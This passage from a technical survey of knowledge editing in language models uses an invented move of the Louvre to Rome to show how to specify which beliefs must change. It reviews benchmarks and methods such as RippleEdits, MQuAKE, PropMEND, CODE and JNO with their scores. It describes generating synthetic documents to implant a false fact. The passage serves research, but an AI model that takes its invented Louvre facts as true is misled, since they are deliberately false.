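| Must change | The Louvre's city (Paris to Rome) and country (France to Italy). The same for the *Mona Lisa* and every other work that moved. Whether the Louvre is in the same city as the Eiffel Tower (yes to no) or the Colosseum (no to yes). |
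| Must stay | The Louvre opened in Paris in 1793 and was there in 2015. Guidebooks from 2015 were right. Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. The Eiffel Tower and the Musée d'Orsay are in Paris. The Louvre's branch in Lens is in France. The Paris metro station Louvre–Rivoli keeps its name. |
| Open | The museum's address in Rome, closing day, ticket price and yearly number of visitors. What the old palace is for now. The model may say that it doesn't know or give a hedged guess. |
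| Likely | Most of the guards speak Italian: 80% to 95%, as a probability stated in a new conversation. |
| Default | Any other belief stays as it was unless the edit and the held-fixed beliefs imply otherwise. |
| Where to stop | Don't trace effects on tourism, trade or politics. Beliefs about them keep their old values. |
| Voice | The model's own answers, in any language, and practical tasks such as planning a trip. In fiction and role-play, the model follows the story. |
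| Contrary evidence | If a user insists on Paris, the model keeps to Rome and mentions the move. If a document from before 2025 places the museum in Paris, the model treats it as out of date, not mistaken. |

Several entries are meant to prevent particular mistakes. The cause of the museum's move is deliberately ordinary, because if a flood had forced it out, the model might reasonably conclude that the Musée d'Orsay, across the river, had flooded too. The entry about the metro station guards against an edit that attaches "Rome" to every phrase containing "Louvre". Keeping the collection under French state ownership is a judgment call, and another editor might prefer to have Italy buy it.

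The list of likely consequences has only one entry, but an editor who cares about such consequences should write more. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used 20 consequences for each false fact, chosen because the fact would make them more probable. Its introduction gives the example of a newly discovered planet, which makes it more likely that astronomy textbooks will change.

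The table is for the editor and the tester. The model that writes the training documents needs the same content as prose, which might begin:

> On 1 June 2025 the Louvre opened in Rome, five months after closing in Paris. The French and Italian governments had agreed that the museum would move and that France would still own the collection. The *Mona Lisa* and the other works from the Paris galleries now hang in Rome. The old palace and its pyramid remain beside the Seine, and the museum's branch in Lens is unaffected.

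The passage deliberately leaves out the new address and the ticket price. A document-writing model tends to invent such details, and if thousands of documents repeat the same invention, the edited model will learn it as a fact. The instructions for the revision stage should therefore include the open list, so the reviser can remove any document that settles an open question.

Before paying for 40,000 documents, the editor can test the description cheaply by putting it in the prompt of a strong model and asking about every entry in the table. Liu and colleagues define what follows from a set of beliefs as whatever a capable language model concludes when it has them in its prompt, and this model need not be the one the editor plans to change. If the strong model still places the *Mona Lisa* in Paris, the description is missing a sentence. If it confidently names a new use for the old palace,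 the description implies something the editor meant to leave open.

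## Testing whether the beliefs that should change do change

Each entry on the must-change list gives a tester an old answer and a new one. Turning the entry into a question takes some care, because a model can give the new answer for the wrong reason, or miss it because it lacks some other piece of knowledge. Here are four questions for the Louvre edit:

| Question | Old answer | New answer | What the model must already know |
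|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Louvre in? | France | Italy | Rome is in Italy |
| In which city can visitors see the *Mona Lisa*? | Paris | Rome | the painting is in the Louvre |
| Which river runs through the city where the *Mona Lisa* hangs? | the Seine | the Tiber | the painting is in the Louvre; the Tiber runs through Rome |
| Could a tourist walk from the Louvre to the Eiffel Tower in an hour? | yes | no | the Eiffel Tower is in Paris; Paris is far from Rome |

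The tester should check the last column before making the edit. If a model never knew which river runs through Rome, its failure on the third question shows nothing about the edit.

The second question is the weakest of the four, because its answer appears in the edit. A model that has only learned to say "Rome" whenever museums come up would answer it correctly. A question about which currency the museum's café takes would be useless, since France and Italy both use the euro and the answer should stay the same after the edit.

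It is also worth recording which wrong answer the model gives. A model that still answers "the Seine" has kept its old belief. One that answers "I don't know" has lost the old belief without gaining the new one, and one that answers "the Thames" has picked up a new mistake.

### How RippleEdits generates its questions

Cohen and colleagues automated this work for their RippleEdits benchmark. They took 2,000 recently added facts from Wikidata, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. They used the recent facts as edits unchanged. In the others, a program replaced the object with the object of another fact that has the same relation. The capital of France might become London, and Bill Gates's wife becomes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who died long ago.

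For each of the 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the relations that depend on it and gave rules for working out their new values. By default, everything not on these lists should stay the same, which is how the benchmark handles the frame problem. The questions stay within two steps of the edit's subject or object in Wikidata's network of facts.

The benchmark has six criteria. The paper illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

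| Criterion | What it covers | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | facts that follow by one of the rules | Carminowe's sibling | Prince |
| Compositionality I | the edited fact, then a fact about the new object | the professions of Prince's siblings | now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | a fact that leads to the subject, then the edited fact | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | now include Carminowe |
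| Subject aliasing | the same fact under another name | the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | now include Carminowe |
| Preservation | other objects of the same relation | Prince's siblings apart from Carminowe | still include Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | other facts about the subject | Prince's mother | the same as before |

The first four criteria test the must-change list and the last two test the must-stay list, so an average over all six mixes two kinds of success.

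### The first results

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models of up to 20 billion parameters, all now very old. MEND uses a separately trained network to convert an ordinary training step into an edit. The averages over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%.

Those averages overstate how well the methods work because they include the easiest criterion, subject aliasing, on which scores were at least 87% in every setting. On GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged only 27% on logical generalization and 38% on each kind of compositionality. Edits to famous subjects were especially hard. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J, it scored 54% on logical generalization for random edits but 5.5% for edits to popular subjects, perhaps because a model knows so many other facts about a famous person that bear on the edited one.

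In-context editing scored best overall, beating ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. But its prompts began with "Imagine that", which made each edit a supposition, while the weight edits installed it as a plain assertion. A model may apply a supposition more readily than an assertion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between editing by prompt and editing weights.

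The scores also leave out many cases. Cohen and colleagues counted a question only if the edit had worked and the model had answered correctly beforehand. The share of questions that passed this filter ranged from 29% for GPT-2 XL on recent facts to 94% for GPT-3 on popular ones. The filter keeps testers from mistaking gaps in a model's earlier knowledge for a failure to spread the edit. But it also means that each model was scored on a different set of questions, and that failed edits don't lower a method's score.

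To see what went wrong, Cohen and colleagues sorted samples of 200 failed answers. These are the results for LLaMA:

| Method | Old answer | Declined to answer | Wrong or unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| Edit in the prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In every setting, at least 68% of the failures were something other than the old answer. Cohen and colleagues describe all of these as erroneous changes to the model's knowledge, which seems too harsh a description of the refusals. If the only new information is that Bill Gates has a different wife, "unknown" is a sensible reply to many questions about his family. GPT-3, the largest model in the study, declined to answer 49% of a sample of logical generalization questions, while LLaMA declined 28%. This probably explains why GPT-3 scored worse on them.

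The automatic scoring also accepted any reply of up to 20 tokens that contained the expected name, so a model could name the new answer, take it back, and still pass.

### Labels that depend on what is held fixed

Cohen and colleagues also checked 200 of their questions by hand and found all of them sound, meaning that the subject and object were the right types of thing for the relation. A question about the capital of Hillary Clinton, for example, would have failed. This check doesn't establish that the expected answer follows from the edit, and two examples in the paper show that the answer may not follow.

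The first is an edit that moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The introduction lists his country of residence among the facts that this changes, and calls such changes "implied". His league does follow from his club, if the tester holds fixed which league Inter Miami plays in. His residence follows only if the tester also assumes that footballers live in the country where their club plays. That is usually true but not always, so his residence belongs with the likely consequences, along with a probability. (A later passage says more cautiously that his residence might change.)

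The second example is the conflict over Prince's mother, mentioned under the third step. She has to stay the same in the table above, but the paper prints this rule for edits to siblings:

(*e*, sibling, *e*′) ∧ (*e*′, mother, *z*) → (*e*, mother, *z*)

With Prince as *e* and Carminowe as *e*′, Carminowe's mother also becomes Prince's mother under the rule. A model that leaves Prince's mother unchanged is therefore wrong under the rule, although the paper's own illustration treats it as right. The program that writes the questions uses the rules to generate must-change tests, and generates must-stay tests only for relations without a rule. If it follows the printed rule, it can't produce the must-stay question in the illustration.

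The rule even conflicts with itself. The preservation criterion requires Tyka Nelson to remain Prince's sister after the edit, so the rule assigns him both her mother and Carminowe's. Prince then has two mothers unless Tyka and Carminowe have the same one.

Inferring that two people are siblings because they share a parent is much safer than the reverse. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, and the tester holds fixed that Lily-Rose Depp is Johnny's daughter, then Jack is her brother, because one shared parent is enough. But we can't tell which parent two people share just from knowing that they are siblings.

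The verdict on each disputed belief depends on the premises:

| Edit | Disputed belief | It changes if the tester holds fixed | It stays if the tester holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messi plays for Inter Miami | Messi lives in France | players live in their club's country | where Messi lives |
| Carminowe is Prince's brother | who Prince's mother is | brothers share a mother, and who Carminowe's mother is | who Prince's mother is |
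| London is the capital of France | London is in the United Kingdom | a capital lies in its own country | which country London is in |

If Prince's mother is held fixed, Carminowe can either keep his own mother, which makes the two men half-brothers, or be given Prince's. *ChainEdit* discusses the same ambiguity for fathers, because a new sibling relationship between two people could mean that the first person's father adopted the second, or that the second person's father adopted the first. The paper's rule format can represent both updates, and the user chooses between them.

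A tester can avoid most of these disputes by writing the held-fixed beliefs next to each expected answer, as in the table of Louvre questions. Anyone who disagrees with an answer can then see which premise they reject. In RippleEdits, the logical generalization scores are most in doubt, because their expected answers come straight from the hand-written rules. Some of the failures behind that 5.5% may be cases where the expected conclusion didn't follow and the model didn't produce it.

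### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark whose questions use the edited fact as one link in a chain. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, a model should also change its answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. Models edited with existing methods recalled the edited facts well but failed badly on such questions.

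The expected answers here are less open to dispute than those for logical generalization. If an edit makes Sunak the prime minister, a tester can work out who the prime minister's spouse now is by assuming only that Sunak's own marriage hasn't changed. The benchmark builds chains of two to four links from 37 Wikidata relations. A language model wrote three phrasings of every question, and the edited model passes if it answers any one of them correctly.

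Even so, many of the labels were wrong. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found that most of the errors came from applying many edits at once. For example, one test case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, but the expected answer to another depends on his original citizenship. When the edits from both cases are applied together, a model that applies the first correctly is marked wrong on the second.

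Edits can invalidate the labels of other cases, and how much this matters depends on which questions the tester asks. In the widely used set of 3,000 cases, editing every case invalidated the labels of 998. Editing only 100 invalidated the labels of 14 of those 100, but also of 2,013 unedited cases, or 67% of the whole set. In a second set, based on real changes over time, editing 100 cases invalidated 76% of the labels. Most studies avoided the problem with unedited cases because they asked only about edited ones. But a tester who also wants to know whether the model still answers unedited questions correctly can't use those labels.

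The Louvre edit would have the same difficulty. "The Louvre is in Italy" is the right answer only as long as Rome stays in Italy. If another edit in the batch moves Rome to France, the tester has to change the label. A must-change list is therefore valid only for a particular set of edits, and a tester who adds an edit has to recheck the list.

Other faults were plain mistakes. In one case the Ford Mustang's manufacturer became Nintendo, and in two others it became Fiat. In 672 cases, all three phrasings of the question left out part of the chain. One question should have been about the religion of the theologian Albert Mohler's employer, but all three phrasings were about Mohler's own religion, so editing his employer could not change the correct answer.

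Zhong and colleagues rewrote the questions and built a tool that removes conflicting edits for each case. The corrections raised scores most for the better methods. Their own method, GWalk, stores edits as triples outside the model, splits each question into steps and looks up every step. With 1,000 edits, its score rose from 36% on the original labels to 57% on the corrected ones. An older method that also stores edits outside the model stayed at about 14%, so the bad labels had hidden much of the difference between the two methods.

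The audit also raises a doubt about methods that learn from the benchmark, because with only 37 relations, its training and test questions are very similar. One such method, PokeMQA, got 31% of the edited questions right in the training portion of a cleaned-up dataset, but only 3% in the test portion. The test portion was harder for every method, but GWalk, which doesn't learn from the dataset, fell only from 62% to 45%.

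### Spreading an edit with rules

Newer methods try to make the related beliefs change, and each needs a source for the must-change list. *ChainEdit* uses rules. For each relation in RippleEdits, it samples up to 10,000 facts from Wikidata and looks for other paths that often connect the same two things. For example, people's nationality often matches the country of the city where they were born. This produces 3,120 candidate rules. A language model then rates each rule, and the method keeps those rated true or usually true. When someone makes an edit, the method applies the matching rules, as it did to Alice's parents in the earlier example, and writes all the resulting changes into the weights together.

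With this addition, MEMIT's score for logical generalization on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18.6% to 58.7%. Three other weight-editing methods improved about as much.

The paper also tests whether missing knowledge caused the low starting scores. Without the rules, a variant of MEMIT scored 19.3% at first and 19.5% once questions relying on facts the model lacked were removed. Putting the intermediate facts in the prompt raised this to only 33.1%. So the models mostly had the facts they needed but failed to combine them.

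The method assumes that what is true in most cases is true in this one. That may not hurt its score, because the benchmark's expected answers come from similar rules. If both assume that siblings share a father, the method gets credit for changing someone's father, whether or not that change follows from the edit. The gain from 18.6% to 58.7% therefore measures both sound reasoning and agreement between the two sets of rules.

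The result also doesn't show that the method works beyond the benchmark's relations, because those are the ones the method mined rules for. Without a rule, an edit doesn't spread at all. This behavior is at least easy to predict, and an editor who disagrees with a rule can delete it.

Rules are still a common way to choose which facts should change, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses them. On its test questions, five existing editing methods changed an average of 63% of those facts in GPT-J. That is far above the scores of around 20% in *ChainEdit*, so figures based on different sets of questions aren't comparable.

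### Learning from example questions

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) uses examples instead of rules. It builds on MEND, an earlier method that changes how a model learns a new sentence. Ordinary training on the sentence produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each weight to make that sentence more likely. MEND adds a second network, called a hypernetwork, that modifies the gradient before it is applied. The original hypernetwork learned to make edits that held up when someone reworded the question, whereas PropMEND's learns to make edits that let the model answer questions about the consequences of the new fact.

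Suppose that *W* stands for the original weights and *W*′ for the edited ones, and that each training edit comes with *P* questions *q*ᵢ and answers *a*ᵢ. The hypernetwork learns to minimise

−(*c*/*P*) Σᵢ log *p*<sub>*W*′</sub>(*a*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ) + KL(*p*<sub>*W*</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>*W*′</sub>)

The first term falls as the edited model becomes more likely to answer the questions correctly. The second measures how much the edit changes the model's answers to unrelated questions, and *c* sets the balance between the two. The example questions serve as a must-change list, and the hypernetwork has to generalise from them to new edits. When Liu, Durrett and Choi went back to training on rewordings, accuracy on questions about consequences fell from 57% to 11%.

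They also found a weakness in RippleEdits. In 46% of their test questions about facts that should change, the expected answer appeared word for word in the edit. These are the scores for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer doesn't appear in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary training on the new sentence | 76.0% | 7.8% |
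| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Ordinary training scores very well in the first column and slightly worse than doing nothing in the second. The model has learned to repeat the edit. Pooling the two columns would wrongly suggest that this method spreads edits well, so the question about the Tiber is a better test than the one about the *Mona Lisa*'s city.

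PropMEND's 22.4% is the best score for a weight edit, but it is still low, partly because many of the questions are about obscure people and Liu, Durrett and Choi, unlike Cohen and colleagues, kept the ones the model had no way of answering. They therefore built a second test from well-known things. Each edit introduces an invented person or company and links it to three real things of the same kind, such as countries. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model must then answer questions such as what the currency is in the country where he was born.

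This test also separates consequences like those in the training examples from new ones. Some questions involve countries, languages or other things that the hypernetwork never encountered in training. Others involve relations it never encountered, so that a hypernetwork trained on capitals might have to deal with currencies. These are the scores for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Nothing new | New things | New relations | Both new |
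|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, scaled up | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| New facts in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

The original method loses about half its accuracy when the relations are new, and nearly three quarters when the entities are new too. The scaled-up version used 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000, and a hypernetwork with more than twice as many parameters as the model it edited. It came close to a perfect score on familiar relations and entities but gained almost nothing when both were new. The hypernetwork seems to have learned to spread edits along particular relations more than in general. The model could use the facts far more flexibly when they were in its prompt, so it had the knowledge it needed.

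Even these results come from an easy case. Jacobson is invented, so the model has no old belief about him to replace, and the answers follow directly from the links in the edit. To use PropMEND for museums, an editor would have to supply many examples of museums moving, with questions and answers about their countries and collections. Those answers would determine whether an edit that moves a museum also moves its paintings.

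### Learning from a story

Li and colleagues' experiments with invented news stories, described in the first step, were part of developing an editing method called CODE. It needs neither rules nor example consequences. The editor supplies a story that explains how the new fact came about, and training proceeds in two stages:

1. The unedited model, with the story in its prompt, produces several lines of reasoning about the edited question. The method keeps the one that makes the new answer most likely, and trains a copy of the model to reproduce it without the story.
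2. The copy then writes its own replies, still without the story. At each token, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the original model, which still has the story in its prompt.

If *y* is a reply written by the copy, the second stage minimises

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> KL(*p*<sub>original</sub>(· | *q*, story, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>) ‖ *p*<sub>copy</sub>(· | *q*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>))

where *q* is the question and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the reply up to token *t*.

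Li and colleagues tested the result on a corrected version of the MQuAKE questions. One of the methods they compared it with was *CaKE* (2025), which also trains the model on multi-step examples, so they gave CODE similar examples in a second version. The table shows accuracy on two-step questions, and how often the model stated the edited fact and then took it back:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Llama: took it back | Qwen2.5 7B: correct | Qwen: took it back |
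|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10% | 24% | 31% | 29% |
| AlphaEdit | 14% | 29% | 31% | 31% |
| CODE | 67% | 7% | 75% | 6% |
| CaKE, with multi-step examples | 69% | 14% | 88% | 29% |
| CODE, with multi-step examples | 79% | 3% | 77% | 2% |

The plain version of CODE is more informative about scope because its training covers only the edited question, so any success on the two-step questions comes from the model combining the new fact with others by itself. Accuracy also held up on longer chains, at 61% for Llama and 76% for Qwen on four-step questions.

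The story mattered more for Llama than for Qwen. When Li and colleagues repeated the training with the bare fact in place of the story, accuracy on two-step questions fell to 15% for Llama but only to 62% for Qwen. Most of Qwen's improvement over MEMIT therefore came from the way it was trained. But as noted earlier, Qwen took back the edited fact far more often without the story. Similarly, Qwen answered more multi-step questions correctly with CaKE than with CODE, but often contradicted the CaKE edit when asked about it directly. Testers therefore need to measure both accuracy on multi-step questions and whether the model sticks to the edited fact.

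Because CODE starts afresh for each edit, it has no fixed set of training relations to generalize beyond. But the benchmark covers only 37 relations and only questions that chain facts. It doesn't test disputed consequences, such as whether a person given a new brother also has a new mother. With CODE, the answer depends on what the unedited model would conclude from the story. If the story says that the Louvre moved to Rome but doesn't mention its collection, the model has to guess where the *Mona Lisa* went, and training then stores that guess in the weights. The editor can see the guess beforehand by running the prompt check from the previous section on the unedited model.

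## Testing whether everything else stays as it was

A tester can check every item on the must-change list for the Louvre edit, but the must-stay list has no end, because by default it includes every belief the edit should not change. The tester can check only a sample of that list, and the result depends heavily on which beliefs the sample includes.

A random sample is weak evidence that an edit left everything else unchanged. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 random questions and every answer is the same as before. With 95% confidence, that shows only that the edit changed fewer than about 0.3% of the model's answers. If the model can answer a million questions, up to about 3,000 answers could still have changed, and they are likely to be about museums, Paris and Rome, where users will probably notice the changes.

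Broad exams have the same weakness. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports a locality test based on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Even after editing with the worst method, Llama 3 scored only 1.17% below the unedited model. The paper's own locality questions separated the methods more clearly.

### Asking about the neighbours

The CounterFact test of Meng and colleagues covers facts closer to the edit, about neighbours such as the Eiffel Tower. It counts the tower's location as preserved if the edited model still assigns "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". This is a weak test, because a model that now places the tower in London can pass.

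Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the test harder by putting the edit in front of each question. For the Louvre, the prompt would be "The Louvre is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Mentioning the edited subject exposed damage that the original prompts had missed. This makes sense for methods like ROME, which attach the new value to the subject's name. The damage matters because tourists often ask about the museum and the tower in one conversation. However, the word "Rome" in the prompt might mislead even an unedited model, so a tester should give the edited and unedited models the same prompt and count only the edited model's extra errors.

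### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Both of these tests use an answer key. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that a key is the wrong standard, because preserving a belief means giving the same answer as before, right or wrong. They asked an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a widely used factual dataset, and only about a third of its answers agreed with the key. Only 0.5% of those matched the key's exact wording. For example, the model might write "MIT" where the key has the full name.

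A more lenient scoring method gives the model the start of the correct answer and checks whether it predicts the rest. This rewards guessing, because anyone who sees "Massachusetts" can continue with "Institute of Technology". The model still scored 38% by this method on the questions where its own answer disagreed with the answer key.

Liu, Xu and colleagues instead compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the edit. One of their measures is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if nothing has changed. The other is easier to read. If *S*<sub>*k*</sub> and *S*′<sub>*k*</sub> are the *k* most likely tokens before and after the edit, then

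overlap = |*S*<sub>*k*</sub> ∩ *S*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / *k*

To find out which measures detect damage, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, whose formula includes an adjustable weight for protecting old knowledge. They varied this weight by a factor of 10,000:

| Weight on protecting old knowledge | Usual neighbour score | Most likely token unchanged | Overlap of ten most likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
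| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 73.8% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 70.8% |

The usual score barely changes, and under the strongest protection it is higher than the unedited model's. The third column shows that at the usual setting, the edits changed the most likely token on nearly a quarter of the questions they should not have affected.

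The new measures also rank editing methods more consistently across datasets. The rank correlation between two datasets' orderings of ten methods (1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders) was 0.28 and −0.09 for the older scores and between 0.75 and 0.97 for the new ones. AlphaEdit and MEMIT are almost level on the usual neighbour score, but AlphaEdit changed the most likely token more often on both datasets.

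A tester should read these figures alongside the success rate of the edits, because a method that did nothing would score 100%. WISE, for example, left the most likely token unchanged on 98% of the CounterFact questions, but only 18% of its edits took effect.

The comparison also counts every difference as damage, even a harmless change of wording. It is best for screening. The tester can run thousands of must-stay questions, then read the answers to those where the probabilities moved most.

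### Ripple curves

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, replace the single locality score with a curve that shows how unintended damage varies with distance from the target. Let *U*(θ, *c*) be the accuracy of model θ on questions about topic *c*, and let θ′ be the model after the change. The loss on that topic is

Δ(*c*) = *U*(θ, *c*) − *U*(θ′, *c*)

The ripple curve for a target *t* gives the average loss over all topics at distance *x*:

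*R*(*x*) = E[Δ(*c*) | *d*(*t*, *c*) = *x*]

Rinberg and colleagues applied this to unlearning. They started with 1,273 questions about biological weapons from WMDP, a benchmark for checking whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge. A language model reduced the questions to 584 topics, and a search system found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic. The language model then wrote five questions about each article, producing 352,961 different questions. For the influenza B virus, the closest articles are about other flu viruses, articles ranked 100 to 250 are about virology more generally, and articles ranked beyond 500 include "Lists of films".

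In tests of eight unlearning methods on Llama 3, every method did the most damage near the target, and accuracy generally recovered with distance from it. The recovery was smooth for ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the topic. TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance, although all eight methods had shown little harm in earlier tests with MMLU.

The curves seem to depend more on the unlearning method than on the model. ELM's curves were nearly identical on four base models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The evidence for a second method, RMU, covers only two of these models. If the pattern holds more widely, an editor could learn what kind of damage a method does by trying it on a small model first. Accuracy also changed with the amount of training. ELM's dropped sharply and then partly recovered, while RMU's kept falling.

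Accuracy also fell much less on new questions about the target topics than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues take this to mean the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge. A tester who reused the original questions would wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten the subject.

### Why distance cannot replace the lists

For unlearning, Rinberg and colleagues want large losses close to the target and small ones far away, but they decline to specify what a good curve looks like in between. A flat curve could mean too much damage in one application and acceptable suppression in another. The editor has to decide which it is, and distance in meaning doesn't determine the answer.

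One reason is that the search system measures similarity between texts, which often depends on shared words. The article ranked closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name. A food dye called Citrus Red 2 comes second, and the family of herbicides that Agent Orange belongs to comes third. The same rank can also reflect different degrees of relatedness for different topics. The 400th article for influenza may still be closely related, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off the subject. When crowd workers picked the closer of two topics, they agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time if one was very close and the other distant, but only about half the time if both were distant.

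Even a perfect measure of similarity would not separate the must-change list from the must-stay list. The Musée d'Orsay is very similar to the Louvre, but it must stay in Paris. The Tiber has little to do with the Louvre, but after the edit it is the answer to "Which river runs through the city where the *Mona Lisa* hangs?" If a tester scored the Louvre edit against the old answers and averaged over everything at a given distance, moving the Orsay to Rome would count the same as moving the *Mona Lisa* there. The tester should first sort the questions into the three lists, then draw the curve for the must-stay questions alone.

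### Measuring spread and damage together

Huang, Liu and colleagues, whose figure of 63% for facts that changed correctly came up in the previous section, also measured the damage from the same edits. Each edit has a set *C* of facts that should change and a set *S* of facts that should stay. If *f* is the model before the edit and *f*⁺ the model after it, then

propagation rate = |{*i* ∈ *C* : *f*⁺ gives the new answer to *i*}| / |*C*|

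disturbance rate = |{*j* ∈ *S* : *f* is right about *j* and *f*⁺ is wrong}| / |*S*|

These are the results for single edits to GPT-J:

| Method | Propagation rate | Disturbance rate |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| **Average** | **62.5%** | **64.7%** |

An edit was about as likely to disturb a fact it should have left alone as to update one it should have changed. The disturbance rate understates the problem because *S* includes facts the model had never learned and so couldn't lose.

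These rates are far worse than ROME's results on CounterFact, probably because most of the facts that should stay the same here are about the edited subject itself. When an edit changes the president of the United States, for example, these facts include the country's capital and currency. A method that attaches the new answer to the subject's name is most likely to damage such facts. AlphaEdit did the most damage even though it guarantees to protect a sample of Wikipedia facts, since that sample might not include the ones tested.

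A program generated both sets, using *ChainEdit*'s rules for the facts that should change. A language model checked a sample from RippleEdits and accepted 95% of the must-change entries and 97% of the must-stay entries, so incorrect entries probably explain little of the damage.

In one example, the edit moves the basketball player LeBron James from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Los Angeles Lakers. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the model also gave the Lakers as the team that drafted him, when it was Cleveland. With AlphaEdit, the model got the drafting team right but still gave Cleveland's arena as his team's home. Another edit corrects the creator of the manga *Attack on Titan* from Mathias Currat to Hajime Isayama. After ROME made this edit, the model gave "Mathias Currat" as the name of the giants in the story.

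### Why spread and damage go together

All these facts pass through the same weight matrix, and a single change to the matrix has to update some and spare others. Huang, Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how well this can work. Suppose the change can have a size of at most *B*. It has to alter the output for the edited fact's key *k* by an amount *r*, and leave the output for a must-stay key exactly as it was. If *d* is the cosine similarity between the two keys, then

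‖*r*‖ ≤ *B*‖*k*‖√(1 − *d*²)

When the keys are at right angles, *d* is 0 and the must-stay fact doesn't limit the edit. At a similarity of 0.9, the largest possible alteration is 44% of what it would otherwise be, and at 0.99 it is 14%. At such high similarities, the editor has to accept a weaker edit, a larger change to the weights, or some damage to the must-stay fact.

The measurements on GPT-J fit this account. Disturbance rose steadily with the similarity between the edited key and the must-stay keys, and was also higher where the must-stay keys lay close together. Propagation was highest at moderate similarity and could fall again when close neighbours needed different new answers. These are correlations across existing edits, so they don't prove that similarity causes the damage.

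### Refusing an edit

To manage the conflict, Huang, Liu and colleagues developed JNO (Joint Neighborhood Optimization), which plans the new values for the edited fact and its must-change neighbours together, before it alters any weights. For each fact *i* with new answer *o*<sub>*i*</sub>, it looks for a value *v*<sub>*i*</sub> that helps to minimise

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> −log *P*(*o*<sub>*i*</sub> | *v*<sub>*i*</sub>) + α Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1 + *d*<sub>*i*</sub>)‖*v*<sub>*i*</sub> − *Wk*<sub>*i*</sub>‖² + β Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> *s*<sub>*ij*</sub>‖*v*<sub>*i*</sub> − *v*<sub>*j*</sub>‖²

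The first sum makes the new answers likely. The second penalises large changes, especially for a fact whose key is close to a must-stay key (*d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the fact's highest similarity to any must-stay key). The third discourages giving very different values to facts with similar keys, for which *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> is large.

JNO then averages −log *P* over the tokens of each new answer, and rejects the edit if this average exceeds 1.4 for the edited fact or for more than one of its must-change neighbours. An average of 1.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 25% per token. On Llama 3, JNO rejected 31 of 839 requests. Rejections were more common for rarely edited subjects, and for relations such as place of death and citizenship.

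The table shows the scores on RippleEdits' own questions after all 839 requests, which the methods processed in batches of ten. Refused requests count as they stand, with no edit made:

| Method on Llama 3 | Edit succeeds | Logical generalization | Other facts about the subject stay | Other objects of the same relation stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 55.7% | 41.4% |
| JNO, never refusing | 98.9% | 66.4% | 66.5% | 57.2% |
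| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 72.4% | 63.8% |

Refusing fewer than 4% of the edits raised both must-stay scores by about six points. The gain can exceed the share of refused edits because each batch starts from the model the previous batch produced, so one bad edit can spoil answers about many others. Even so, JNO failed more than a quarter of the questions in one must-stay column and more than a third in the other.

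The problem also affects reasoning models. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason before answering, JNO preserved 60% of CounterFact neighbours, compared with 51% for AlphaEdit and 56% for the best of the other methods tested.

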